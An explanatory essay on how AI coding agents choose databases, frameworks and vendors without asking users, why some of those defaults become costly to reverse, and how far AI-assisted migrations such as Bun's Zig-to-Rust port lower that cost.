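# How AI agents should handle early technical choices that are costly to reverse

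## What it means for an agent's default to close off a choice

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and changes software on a user's behalf. Well-known examples are Claude Code, Codex and Devin. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes such an agent as a large language model that works in a loop, reading and writing files, executing commands and running tests until it reaches the goal or some stopping condition. People usually give the agent a goal without specifying how to build the software, so it has to make many choices itself, and some of them are hard to reverse.

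In a hypothetical example, a partner at a small accounting firm asks an agent for a web app in which clients upload invoices and staff approve them. The agent has the app working within an hour. To build it, the agent has picked a web framework (ready-made code that determines how pages and server code fit together), a cloud vendor's document store (a database that keeps each invoice record as a free-form document and has its own way of reading and writing them), a file storage service for the scanned invoices, and a login system. It did not present any of these as a choice. The partner tries the login page and the upload button and is pleased with both.

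The request specified who uploads and who approves, but not where to store the records. When the request leaves a choice like that open, the agent's pick is a default. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) note in *Architecture Without Architects* that a developer who types "a todo app with auth" gets a database, a login system and a host together within seconds, with no recorded reasons. The database varies with the agent. In *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a 2026 study by Amplifying, a company that sells such benchmarks to toolmakers, Claude Code picked a database 45 times. It chose PostgreSQL, an open-source relational database, 24 times and never chose Google's Firebase. The agent in Google AI Studio, however, has Firebase built in. According to Firebase's *From prompt to production* (2026), that agent detects from the prompt when an app needs storage or logins and offers to set up Firestore,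 a document store, along with Google's login service. So the firm's database may depend on which agent the partner used.

On the first afternoon, the document store is only a default. It becomes a commitment as later work, stored data and outside parties come to depend on it: the code of the approval screen, thousands of invoice records, and a bookkeeping program that fetches the approved invoices every night. Suppose that after a year the partners want reports that combine invoices, clients and staff hours in ways they did not foresee. A relational database, which keeps records in linked tables, would suit those reports better, and the firm could easily have chosen one on the first afternoon. It is now a foreclosed option, meaning one that was open at the start but has become too costly to take. The obstacle is the switching cost, which is everything it takes to replace the original choice,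 from new code and moved data to downtime and retraining. *Don't get locked up into avoiding lock-in* (Hohpe, 2019) uses "lock-in" as another name for switching cost.

Software engineers call choices of this weight architectural decisions. In *The Software Architect's Role in the Digital Age*, Hohpe, Ozkaya and colleagues (2016) recall that architects were traditionally responsible for "decisions that are costly to change." That definition covers the firm's choice of document store but not the colour of its upload button. Konrad and colleagues apply the term more widely, to any choice of framework, database or login system. If the firm tries an app for a week and throws it away, its choice of database is an architectural decision only in this wider sense, because the choice never caused anyone any difficulty.

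Sign-off is a person's informed approval of a particular choice before it takes effect. A click does not always amount to sign-off. In Google AI Studio, a card appears and the user presses "Enable Firebase". The card has an optional setting for the project and the database location, and Firebase's documentation warns that the location is permanent. The user does approve the choice before it takes effect, but for the partner at the accounting firm this would still fall short of sign-off, because the card presents only one vendor's database and no alternatives to compare it with.

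### When a default is a problem

Most defaults are harmless, and an agent that stopped to discuss each one would be useless. A default becomes a problem when three conditions all hold: it matters to the user, it becomes hard to reverse, and the user never saw an alternative.

The location of the database is a good test case because nobody can change it later, and a user who ignores the optional setting never thinks about it. Suppose the vendor offers two data centres in the firm's own country, a few hundred kilometres apart and at the same price, and the agent's setup permanently picks one. The firm loses nothing, because invoices won't load noticeably faster or slower from either site. If one of the sites is abroad and the law requires client records to stay in the country, the choice is just as permanent, but it now matters which site the agent picks.

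A default can matter and go unnoticed yet still be easy to reverse. Amplifying gave Claude Code, running Anthropic's model Fable 5, the request "add caching" on a small Python project. A cache keeps copies of recent results so that the app can answer faster, and without one, staff would notice the wait for a list of pending invoices. The agent wrote its own cache in the app's memory instead of installing Redis, the separate server usually used for this, and put it behind a small interface so that Redis could replace it later. All 16 handwritten caches in the study came with a note naming Redis as the replacement. Even if nobody at the firm reads the note, the harm is slight, because entries in this cache expire after 30 seconds by default and a developer can swap that one component without moving any old data.

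The remaining case is an important, binding choice that someone makes knowingly. Hohpe calls this "accepted lock-in", where a team takes a product that will be hard to leave because it offers something competing products lack. He adds that a team with a small application may happily use one cloud vendor's own services, since it will probably never migrate and the services save it work every week. If the agent had told the partner that the document store needs almost no upkeep but would be laborious to leave, and the partner had chosen it over a relational database for the low upkeep, the firm might still regret the choice a year later, but it would have made that choice knowing the tradeoff.

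Whether the user saw an alternative matters even when the user is the partner of an accounting firm and has no opinion about databases. The partner knows things about the firm that the agent does not, such as that a merger with another practice is under discussion, or that the auditors want every record in a form they can query themselves. Facts like these can decide between two databases, but the partner won't mention them unless somebody raises the choice. Because such facts matter, nobody can tell from the technology alone whether a default is important. The sample app that Firebase uses to advertise its integration stores heirloom recipes, and picking the same document store without telling the user is probably of no consequence there.

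### Why a guard on commands does not catch it

People tend to fear that a coding agent will take a single destructive action, such as deleting a live database. The harm is done as soon as one command runs, but anyone who reads that command beforehand can see what it will do, so a prompt that makes the agent stop and ask a person first has a fair chance of preventing it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), which surveyed developers about their work with agents, distinguishes between checking the code an agent produces and checking the actions it takes along the way, whose effects may never appear in that code. Both checks are useful, but neither is likely to catch a commitment to a technical choice that is costly to reverse.

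In the firm's project, the agent builds on the vendor's document store through a series of small changes. It installs the vendor's library, which one command can remove, and writes a function that saves an invoice. A week later it adds the approval screen, then the nightly export. A careful reviewer would rightly approve each change, since each is sound and can be undone with version control, which records every edit so that a developer can restore earlier code. Meanwhile, the clients have started uploading records. Restoring the old code does not move those records out of the vendor's store or convert them to another format, and the bookkeeping program still tries to read them from that store.

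Beck (2022), in *Reversible Structure Changes*, similarly distinguishes the structure of code from its effects in the world. A programmer who dislikes a newly extracted helper function can fold it back in, but a tax office cannot undo sending out 100,000 notices with the wrong number on them. The comparison only partly fits the invoice app. Beck's notices go wrong all at once and somebody spots the error, while the firm's records build up one correct upload at a time without anything failing.

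According to Firebase, the agent in Google AI Studio cannot directly delete or edit entries in a user's Firestore database, though it can write app code that does. This is a sensible guard against data loss, but the same agent, after one click, sets up a database in a location that the user can never change within that project. If the user later deletes the app in AI Studio, the Firebase project, database and login configuration remain, and the user must remove them by hand in a separate console.

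Prompts on individual commands also become somewhat less effective as users get used to them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than newcomers, although they also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works when something on the screen looks wrong, but installing a popular database library looks normal. A rule can apply to the choice instead of the command. Konrad and colleagues give the example of "no new database dependencies without review", which would have stopped the firm's agent once, at the only point where stopping was easy.

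### Architecture, and doors that open one way

Worry about such choices is much older than coding agents, and its best-known statement in software is Martin Fowler's column "Who Needs an Architect?" (*IEEE Software*, 2003). In his *Software Architecture Guide*, Fowler traces the column's core idea to an email from the computer scientist Ralph Johnson. One common definition held that architecture is the set of design decisions a team needs to make early. Johnson objected that teams don't strictly have to settle these matters at the start, but only feel a need to have them right by then. In a passage excerpted in Brodwall's *Fowler on Architecture* (2003), Fowler says people feel that need because they perceive those things as hard to change. That perception can be wrong, so a team may agonise over a choice that is easy to undo or give too little thought to one that is hard to undo.

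*First Kill the Architects* (pragdave, 2003) reports that Fowler, in a talk in Bergen in May 2003, said an architect's role is to become redundant by finding ways to build systems in which everything can be changed. His example was databases and their schemas, the layouts of their records. Part of this thinking came from Enrico Zaninotto, an economist at the University of Trento. Beck (2015) called Zaninotto's 2002 keynote to a programming conference the clearest technical talk he had ever seen. Fowler took from it the idea that irreversibility is one of the main causes of complexity. He therefore wrote that an architect should "remove architecture" by eliminating irreversibility from software designs, a remark from the column quoted in Column 2's *Irreversibility breeds complexity* (2006).

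By 2015 Fowler had a shorter definition of architecture, which Cordes summarizes in *Martin Fowler defines Software Architecture* as the decisions that are both important and hard to change, such as the choice of programming language. InfoQ (2015) reported him as saying that the two properties often go together. The definition doesn't mention whether anybody saw an alternative. It hardly needed to, because Fowler had in mind people who knowingly made these decisions themselves, whereas nobody at the accounting firm chose its architecture.

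Outside software, the same idea is better known from Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive. In his April 2016 letter to shareholders, he warned large companies against a "one-size-fits-all" way of deciding, as the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016) reported. Some decisions are one-way doors, which people cannot go back through if they dislike the other side. These call for slow deliberation and wide consultation. Most decisions are two-way doors, and individuals with good judgment or small groups should make them quickly, according to the passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *Unconventional and Determined* (2024). Bezos added a rule for how much deliberation a choice deserves, which Fowler's definition lacks. A coding agent needs such a rule because it must decide many times an hour whether to go ahead or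 ask.

Two categories, reversible and irreversible, are too few. Bezos's one-way doors include decisions that are "nearly irreversible", and Amazon's shareholder letter for 2024 describes a one-way door as one that is "quite difficult (if not impossible)" to walk back through. Very little in software is strictly impossible to undo; with enough money and patience, the firm can always move its invoices. Hohpe gives the example of a team that avoids Amazon's proprietary service for running applications by adopting Kubernetes, an open-source system for the same job. The team no longer depends on the vendor, but it now depends on Kubernetes, including its interfaces and configuration files. Every option has some switching cost, and a team can compare the amounts. In a later article, Hohpe proposes measuring lock-in as the cost of switching multiplied by the likelihood of needing to switch, which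 places decisions on a scale instead of sorting them into two groups.

The difficulty of reversing a choice also changes over time. fffej's blog post *Two-way doors sometimes lock behind you* compares a reversible decision to a financial option, the right to buy something later at a fixed price. In software, the equivalent of that price is the work needed to reverse the choice, and it goes up each time someone builds on top of it. The firm could have replaced its document store on the first afternoon by asking the agent to start again. After a month it would have had to move the first invoices, and after a year it would have had to move them with the nightly export running and clients uploading throughout. The choice would have become harder to reverse gradually, not on any single day. fffej's claim that the price only ever rises is too strong, though. Several cloud vendors have adopted the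 interface of S3, Amazon's file storage service, and Hohpe counts S3 among the products that are relatively easy to leave for that reason. If the agent put the firm's scanned invoices there, that part of the app may be fairly easy to move even after years of use.

Choices that are costly to reverse are still uncommon. Google's Abseil *Performance Tip of the Week #87* starts from a strong presumption that most software decisions are easy to reverse, and Amazon likewise calls the vast majority of decisions two-way doors, meaning they can be undone. The invoice app will involve dozens of choices that nobody needs to hear about, such as which library formats its dates. The few exceptions can look just like the rest on the day the agent makes them, when replacing any of them would take an afternoon at most. An estimate of the replacement cost on that day is therefore of little use to the firm.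 It needs to know what replacing the document store would cost when the partners are likely to want something else.

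## How coding agents choose frameworks, storage and vendors

The agent picked the accounting firm's document store in seconds, and much of what shaped that choice was in place before the partner typed anything. Konrad and colleagues surveyed six coding tools and identified five mechanisms through which agents make architectural decisions. One is model selection. Language models differ in how they structure code, so a developer who picks another model from a menu may also be picking another architecture. A less obvious mechanism is task decomposition. Claude Code hands parts of a job to sub-agents that work on individual files, and Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, runs background agents in parallel copies of a project. The program's structure then tends to follow the way the work was divided. If one sub-agent writes the firm's upload page and another writes the approval screen, they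 may each include their own code for reading the document store.

The mechanism called default configuration applies when nobody has given the agent any rules. Developers can restrict its choices by writing a file such as AGENTS.md, which the agent reads before it starts. Without one, the agent defaults to what was common in its training data. Ong reaches a similar view in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* from the system prompts of Claude Code and Codex, the standing instructions that Anthropic and OpenAI give their agents. Neither prompt contains a framework preference. Claude Code's instructions are to follow the conventions of the existing code, which a new project doesn't have.

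Scaffolding moves the decision even further from the user. Many tools start a project from a template that already includes a framework, a database, a login system and a host. Whoever wrote the template chose these, perhaps years earlier and for a different kind of app. The last mechanism is the integration protocol, the way the finished app connects to outside services, which the firm's team doesn't choose either. Some newer tools use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections, while older ones write access to particular services directly into the code, which ties the app to the platform that generated it.

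Konrad and colleagues tried to show how a prompt's wording can affect what a coding agent builds, though they do not estimate how much each mechanism contributes. They had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from scratch three times. When the prompt asked for a bot that answers product questions from a list of FAQs, Claude Code wrote 141 lines of code in two files. When the prompt specified replies in a fixed data format, it wrote 472 lines in four files, including code to check each reply and retry after a failure. When the prompt gave the bot three tools (searching a knowledge base, looking up an account and handing over to a person), it wrote 827 lines in six files. Only this last version included SQLite, a small database that keeps its data in a single file.

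The authors offer this as an illustration, not as experimental proof, and they ran each prompt only once, with one agent. Much of the growth occurred because the third chatbot does more than the first. The database is more interesting because the third prompt, as the authors summarize it, lists tools and doesn't mention storage. The agent therefore made a lasting choice about data while handling a request about something else. Storage changed with the wording of the prompt, but all three versions used the same web framework, Express.

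### What Claude Code picks when nobody names a tool

Measuring how often an agent makes a given pick takes many more runs. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) collected 2,430 responses for Amplifying in February 2026. They wrote 100 prompts, with five differently worded prompts for each of 20 categories of tool. One was "i need a database, what should i use", and none named a product. In each of four small starter projects, they ran the prompts that fitted the project three times with each of three Anthropic models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6), and wiped all changes between prompts. A separate Claude Code agent then read the responses and was able to extract a main recommendation from 2,073 of them.

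In some categories, Claude Code almost always picked the same product. GitHub Actions, which runs a project's tests and releases automatically, got 94% of the picks in its category, and Stripe got 91% of the picks for payments. PostgreSQL led among databases with 58%. Across all categories, Claude Code wrote the feature itself in 12% of the picks instead of choosing a product.

The top pick often depended on the type of project. One of the four starter projects is an invoice manager with a client portal, similar to the accounting firm's app. It runs in the browser and has no server of its own. For this project, 70% of the database picks were Supabase, a hosted service that bundles a PostgreSQL database with logins and file storage. For a project built on Next.js, a framework that includes a server, 90% were plain PostgreSQL. So whether the starter project has a server, a detail the partner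 would never think about, could determine whether choosing a database also means choosing the same vendor for the logins and the scanned invoices. Rewording the request did not change the top database pick in any of the five phrasings.

Changing the model sometimes changed the choice, as Konrad and colleagues would expect. In the Next.js project, 79% of Sonnet 4.5's picks for the library that connects the code to the database were Prisma, while Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle, a newer library, every time. Ong and Vikati suggest that more recent training data explains the shift, but Amplifying later listed the same training cutoff, August 2025, for both models. The cause is probably another difference in their training, such as the mix of data.

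In the remaining 357 responses, the extracting agent found no main recommendation. Claude Code had asked a clarifying question in 136 of these and requested permission in 68, which together make up 57% of the 357. The clarifying questions make up under 6% of all 2,430 responses. A request for permission is not necessarily a question about the choice. In one reply that Amplifying printed, Sonnet 4.5 asked for permission to modify the project's files and listed Redis among the things it would add. A user who agrees to that has approved an edit without comparing Redis with any alternative.

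Claude Code most often made no clear pick for feature flags, the switches that turn a feature on for some users and off for others (41% of responses). Background jobs, the tasks an app runs behind the scenes, came next at 39%, while databases were at only 7%. The agent seems to have asked when the right answer depended on a missing detail, such as the expected number of jobs, and to have gone ahead when one answer was popular. How hard the choice would be to undo seems to have mattered little, since a team can usually replace its feature flags more easily than a database that holds a year of invoices.

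### More custom code

In July 2026 Amplifying published a rerun of the same prompts on two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Custom code made up 20.5% of Opus 4.8's picks and 21.4% of Fable 5's, up from 11% for Sonnet 4.5 and 13.7% for Opus 4.6. Amplifying takes the similar results for the two newer models as a sign that their whole generation shares the increase. Both models are from Anthropic, so the results provide little evidence about other companies' models.

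The most frequent pick in six of the categories, with its share of the picks, compares as follows:

| Category | Ong and Vikati, three models | Amplifying, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests and releases | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
| Databases | PostgreSQL, 58% | PostgreSQL, 53% |
| Feature flags | Custom code, 69% | Custom code, 71% |
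| Logins | Custom code, 48% | Custom code, 64% |
| Caching | Redis, 42% | Custom code, 57% |

Amplifying thinks the model now writes its own version of anything it can rebuild with a small amount of code, such as a cache or a feature flag, and still chooses a vendor for what it can't, such as a payment network.

Custom code frees the firm from a vendor, but the firm can still come to depend on the code. The login system is the clearest example. When asked to add logins to the browser-only invoice project, Fable 5 most often wrote its own login system and kept the login data in the browser's local storage. That is enough for a demonstration, but it can't keep one client from reading another's invoices, because users can change anything their own browser stores. Amplifying considers custom code fine for a cache but "worth a second look for auth".

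In one of these cases, Fable 5 told the user that Supabase needs an account and access keys that only the user can create, so it wrote a working substitute and left a note on how to replace it. Nobody was there to open an account during the benchmark, but the partner at the accounting firm could have opened one in a few minutes and might have preferred to. Some of the rise in custom code may therefore reflect what an agent can finish alone, which may differ from what it would build with a person available.

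More reassuringly, the same report found that Fable 5 named no hosting company in 40% of its database answers. In those answers, it typically made an early choice of PostgreSQL, which many companies host, and left the choice of host until the app was ready to go online.

### Different agents, different vendors

In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) gave the same 60 prompts to Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and to OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3. The prompts covered 12 categories and five projects, and Ong ran each combination three times, for a total of 1,470 responses. The two agents had the same top pick in seven of the 12 categories, but in six of those the pick was custom code. The only product that both put first was Grafana, for collecting logs.

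A larger data set, Armature's *Which tools do Claude Code, Codex and Cursor choose?* (2026), covers 16,893 sessions with three agents, 75 code repositories and 1,163 prompt variations. The agents had to carry out the work, not just recommend a tool. According to Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), a blog post about the results, all three agents chose the same vendor in only 42% of cases. When asked to add a voice agent, for example, Claude Code chose Twilio, Cursor chose Vapi and Codex chose an OpenAI service.

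Codex searched the web in 94% of Armature's sessions and Claude Code in about 30%. An agent that doesn't search has to rely on what it learned in training, and prices and free-tier limits may have changed since then. But an agent that does search can give too much weight to what it finds. Agents regularly chose a competitor over Mailgun, an email service, after reading on its pricing page that the free plan keeps data for one day. That limit may not matter to a firm that intends to pay.

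Armature and Amplifying got very different results for databases. Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL, made up 66% of Armature's database picks and none of Fable 5's. Much of this gap probably arises because Armature counted the vendor the agent had connected, while Amplifying recorded PostgreSQL as the pick and treated Neon as a place to run it. The share of custom code varies similarly. Pinggy gives 19% for Claude Code in Armature's sessions, and Ong found 33% using different categories. The direction of such results is more reliable than any single percentage.

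#### Whether agents favour their makers' products

Ong included two categories because the companies behind the agents own products in them. OpenAI had acquired Statsig, which provides feature flags, and Anthropic had acquired Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser. Codex picked Statsig in 27% of its feature-flag responses, and Claude Code never did. Claude Code picked Bun in 63% of the relevant responses, against 13% for Codex. Claude Code still mentioned Statsig in 28% of its feature-flag responses, and Codex mentioned Bun in 73% of the relevant responses, so unfamiliarity with the other company's product doesn't explain the difference.

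Ong warns that the gaps do not prove deliberate steering, because differences in training data or documentation could also produce them. The agents also differ widely on products that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic owns. Codex picked Cloudflare Workers, a service for running code close to users, in 49% of the relevant responses and Claude Code in 9%. For text messages, Claude Code chose Twilio 59% of the time and Codex 25%. These gaps of 40 and 34 percentage points have no apparent commercial reason, so the 27-point gap on Statsig is weak evidence of favouritism. The gap on Bun is wider, at 50 points, but it is based on only 30 responses from each agent.

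In hosting, the preference is visibly built into the product. Amplifying reported in its October 2026 research index that Dots, an OpenAI agent, builds apps by default on OpenAI's own platform, which uses Cloudflare's technology, rather than on separate third-party services. When Amplifying gave the same app prompt to Dots and another agent, Muse, Dots published its app through ChatGPT Sites, which OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites* describes as a way to create, publish and share interactive websites and lightweight apps. As with Google AI Studio and Firebase, choosing the agent largely determines the host.

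That can suit a small project well, and OpenAI advises that some projects may need a different tool or a larger engineering effort. But the accounting firm's app would look lightweight at first and might outgrow the platform later.

#### Who pays for the measurements

Both companies behind these measurements sell to tool vendors. Armature sells them "growth services" and presents its study as part of its work on influencing what agents choose. Besides its benchmarks, Amplifying sells vendors advice on how to get agents to use their products. Both companies therefore benefit if vendors believe that agents' choices will decide their future and that they can influence those choices.

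This interest casts more doubt on the firms' claims about market power than on their counts. Ong and Vikati published the raw responses of the February study, so anyone can recount the picks. Armature's percentages are harder to judge because it kept only 5,292 of its sessions, less than a third of the total, for the published analysis. Vendors' efforts to influence agents are also a problem for users. If a vendor makes its product the default, the pick rate goes up whether or not the product suits the people who end up with it.

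### Popular choices that do not fit the task

To show that a pick is bad, and not just frequent, researchers need tasks for which they can defend a better answer in advance. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) wrote five project descriptions for which they considered Python a poor choice, including a trading platform that has to react very fast. Python runs slowly, and compiled languages such as C++ or Rust usually suit such work better. The researchers asked eight language models to write the initial code, 100 times per project. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust.

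They then asked the same models to rank the best languages for each project. A model's top recommendation matched the language it had used most in only seven of the 40 combinations. The models tended to write Python even though they did not recommend it highly for these tasks. A model may therefore choose a poor default even when it could name a better option if asked.

The models' use of Python is partly defensible. A request for initial code is a request for a first draft, and a programmer might well use Python to sketch a system that needs to be fast before writing it properly in another language. The models are also old. They include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they worked without tools or project files. The study found that they favored established libraries. In the web server project, they used Flask in 88% of responses and the newer FastAPI in 9%. Ong and Vikati found nearly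 the reverse with later models, which tended to move to newer tools.

*A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) followed up the earlier benchmark by examining 26,760 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that five coding agents made to public repositories. The agents imported 3,988 different outside libraries, whereas each model in the benchmark had used fewer than 40 across hundreds of tasks. The paper suggests that the context in an existing project leads agents to use a broader range of libraries. However, the study does not test the Python result, because an established repository already has a language.

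Their more useful finding for the accounting firm is that only 1.3% of the agents' pull requests added a library that the project didn't already list. Much of the variety in these additions came from a few pull requests that set up entire new projects. An agent mostly works within other people's choices in an established project, but it makes many such choices at once in a new one, which is also when a user without a technical background has the least idea of what to look for.

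### The case for conventional defaults

If most agents choose PostgreSQL and Stripe, the simplest explanation may be that these are good products, which experienced developers choose too. Ong and Vikati concede that they can't separate the effect of a product's quality from that of its frequency in the training data, so their figures don't show that Claude Code is merely repeating what is popular. Its choices also fit the project to some extent. It chose Vercel to host every Next.js project and Railway to host most Python projects, which it would not have done if it were following a fixed list of favourites.

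A conventional tool has advantages even when it is not the best one. Twist and colleagues note that well-known libraries often make code more reliable and easier for people to read and share. If an agent will also maintain the software, it will probably make fewer mistakes with a database it has seen used in thousands of programs. Ong quotes Boris Cherny, the founding engineer of Claude Code, as saying that his team built the product with tools "the model was already fluent in". If the firm stopped using the agent, it would also have less trouble finding a developer who knows the tool.

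Moreover, most users want something that works. Muse, the agent that Amplifying compared with Dots, built servers, databases and logins but never finished publishing its apps. Dots, which has a built-in host, published one. The partner at the accounting firm would surely prefer a working page on OpenAI's platform to a better-designed system that clients can't open.

These are good reasons for an agent to use defaults most of the time. They are weaker when the right answer depends on facts that only the user knows, such as the firm's possible merger. Convergence also has a downside for everyone else. Konrad and colleagues observe that three popular app builders, Bolt.new, Lovable and v0, all default to React, TypeScript and Tailwind. This makes it easier for developers to move between projects, but a security flaw in one of these tools would affect many apps at once.

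Popularity may also become a worse guide to quality. As agents write more of the world's code, the number of projects that use a tool will be weaker evidence of how many people judged it to be good. Ong describes a possible loop in which agents recommend a common tool, more developers adopt it, and their code makes the tool more common in the next round of training data. Ong has not measured the whole loop, and the move from Prisma to Drizzle shows that an established tool can be displaced quickly.

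### Whether users would have chosen differently

The studies count what agents pick but don't show whether users would have picked something else after seeing the alternatives, which matters most for deciding when a default does harm. When agents pick PostgreSQL without mentioning alternatives, the same pick rate could be harmless if nearly every user would have accepted it anyway, or a serious problem if a third of them would have chosen another database because of facts about their business.

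In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of developers' real sessions with coding agents, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of the Claude Code turns analysed, while agents asked for clarification in 3.4%. These figures give only a hint of how users respond to early technical choices, because the objections include every kind of bug and misunderstanding. Users can also only object to what they notice, and they have no reason to complain on the first day about a database that works.

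Armature came closer to the question because its agents could talk with a user. In one example, a novice wants their personal travel app to remember what they typed. The agent recommends Neon because it has a free tier, is simple to install and, unlike Supabase, won't pause an app that the user rarely opens. The novice accepts, and the agent installs it. The novice got more explanation than the partner at the accounting firm did, including a comparison with a competitor. But according to Pinggy, the follow-up instructions in these sessions came from another AI model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. A real traveller might have agreed just as quickly, or might have asked whether a private list of trips needs a hosted database when the phone could store it.

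## What it costs to undo a choice, and how far AI lowers that cost

Suppose the accounting firm's partners decide after a year to switch to a relational database. Someone has to rewrite the code that uses the document store, move the invoices, reconnect the bookkeeping program and help staff and clients adjust. The firm may also owe the old vendor money. These parts of the switching cost grow for different reasons, and coding agents lower some far more than others.

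### What makes each part grow

Changing code takes more work when more places rely on the old choice, and when the old component did more on its own. Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, point out that a team replacing a web framework mostly has to reproduce things the framework did for the app, such as reporting errors or converting the values in a request. Little of this is in the app's own code. Even simple edits take a long time in bulk. Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues (2025), in *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?*, describe moving tests from JUnit 3 to JUnit 4, two versions of a framework for testing Java programs. A person can easily convert one file, but converting 5,359 of them took three months, even with a language model making the edits. The bottleneck was how fast engineers could review the results.

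Stored data becomes harder to move as records pile up and more programs depend on their format. Google had given users, advertising campaigns and other items 32-bit integer IDs, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing one of these IDs to a longer integer by hand took about two years. Developers had to find every use of the ID in several programming languages, then release the changes carefully because other systems read it too. Most of the work the paper describes was in code that handled the ID, so the case is better evidence of how far a data format spreads than of how hard it is to copy records.

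Outside connections include web addresses that clients have saved, identifiers that other companies store and interfaces that their programs call. The more people and programs outside the firm's control rely on them, the harder they are to change. In one of Hong and colleagues' tasks, agents rebuilt a website with React instead of Vue, another framework for web pages. Four models each failed only one of 21,769 checks, and it was the same one. Their versions used a slightly different form of web address, which would have broken every bookmark and shared link to the site. A developer can correct that quickly before release, but after release clients have to replace their bookmarks themselves.

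Downtime and retraining depend on how long the changeover lasts and how many people know the old system. Bun, the JavaScript tool that Anthropic owns, used to be written in the language Zig. Its creator estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that rewriting it in Rust by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features.

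Contracts add to the cost of switching through minimum periods, penalties for leaving early and egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out of their systems. *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, found that egress fees take up the largest share of cloud spending for smaller customers and for those with a lot of stored data. A small firm with years of scanned invoices could fall into both groups.

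Suppose the accounting firm replaces its document store after a year, at a hypothetical cost of $70,000. Of that, $45,000 goes to code, $15,000 to data, $7,000 to client integrations (the connections to other companies' programs) and $3,000 to downtime and retraining. The firm pays its vendor by the month, so ending the contract adds no cost.

### The case that early choices no longer bind

Code makes up almost two thirds of that budget. If agents can rewrite it for very little, the firm has much less reason to worry about its agent's early choices, and at least one company already reasons this way. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described talking to someone from a medium-sized technology company that had just used coding agents to help rewrite its iPhone and Android apps in React Native, a framework that lets the two versions share most of their code. Willison asked why, since agents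 should also make it cheaper to maintain two separate apps. The person replied that React Native now covered everything the apps needed, and that the company could port them back if the decision proved wrong.

The conversation reminded Willison of a remark by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN, and they're increasingly not so." Hashimoto adds that Bun could probably be rewritten in any language its developers want within a week or two, so even its new language, Rust, is expendable.

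Hashimoto was commenting on Bun's move from Zig to Rust, which Sumner did with Claude Code and a pre-release version of Fable 5. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude turned this into a guide. After a trial on three files, copies of Claude started on all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the translation and two others, which saw only the resulting changes, looked for mistakes. Up to 64 copies worked at once. They ported 535,496 lines in 11 days, which cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

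The port broke 19 things that are known to have worked before, and the team has fixed all of them. Most of these regressions came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked a result also did necessary work. Rust leaves that kind of check out of release builds, so the work was done only in debug builds. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 2026, and Willison writes that "barely anyone noticed".

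The website devtake reports that Cloudflare used AI to rebuild parts of the Next.js framework in one week, and that the Ladybird browser project ported its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust in two weeks.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model, and the figure of three engineers for a year is a guess, since nobody did the port by hand. The $165,000 also leaves out the work after the merge, which included 11 rounds of security review. But even if the manual estimate were twice too high, the port would still have been many times faster than one done by hand. Sumner writes that the choice of language was "a one-way decision" for a project like Bun until very recently. Bun, at least, can now reverse that choice.

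Bun was also an unusually favourable case. Its developers had written its tests in TypeScript, so the tests did not depend on the language Bun itself was written in, and the same suite of over a million checks could be used on the new version. The port was also meant to change as little behaviour as possible. Users kept their programs, files and commands, and nobody had to move a database or renegotiate a contract, so nearly all the work of switching was in the code. The React Native company may be in a similar position, since phone apps often keep most of their data on servers that a rewrite of the app doesn't change.

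### How agents do on other projects

Hong and colleagues tested whether agents can carry out such migrations alone. They asked eight models to move each of 20 open-source projects to a different language, framework, platform or build tool (the software that turns source code into a finished program). A run had to replace the old technology completely and pass every check recorded from the original program. Six other agents then each spent an hour looking for remaining differences in behaviour, and the run was accepted only if none of them found one.

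Only 28 of 520 runs met this standard, and 13 of the 20 projects had no successful run. The best setup used Claude Opus 5, scored 47.0 out of 100 and cost about $75 per project. The average scores across all models were 31.4 for build tools, 17.2 for platforms, 12.0 for frameworks and 5.6 for languages. Languages, which Hashimoto considers expendable, were the hardest to replace.

These results seem to contradict Bun's partly because the benchmark set a stricter standard. Of the 340 runs that completed the migration, 58% passed at least 99% of the recorded checks, but only 26% passed them all. Bun's port might well have failed the same test, since users and developers later found 19 regressions in it. For a real company, a version that is 99% right and gets fixed over the following weeks can be a success. The benchmark's agents also worked offline, without help, for at most 30 hours, whereas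 Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching his agents and correcting their process, and had a model that the benchmark did not include.

The newest results, from November 2026, are better. In *XStack*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) had seven agents move 20 machine-learning projects from PyTorch, a library that usually runs on Nvidia's chips, to JAX, which runs on Google's. Opus 5 succeeded with 15 of the 20, at an average cost of $92 per project. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded with nine, and the other five each managed eight or fewer.

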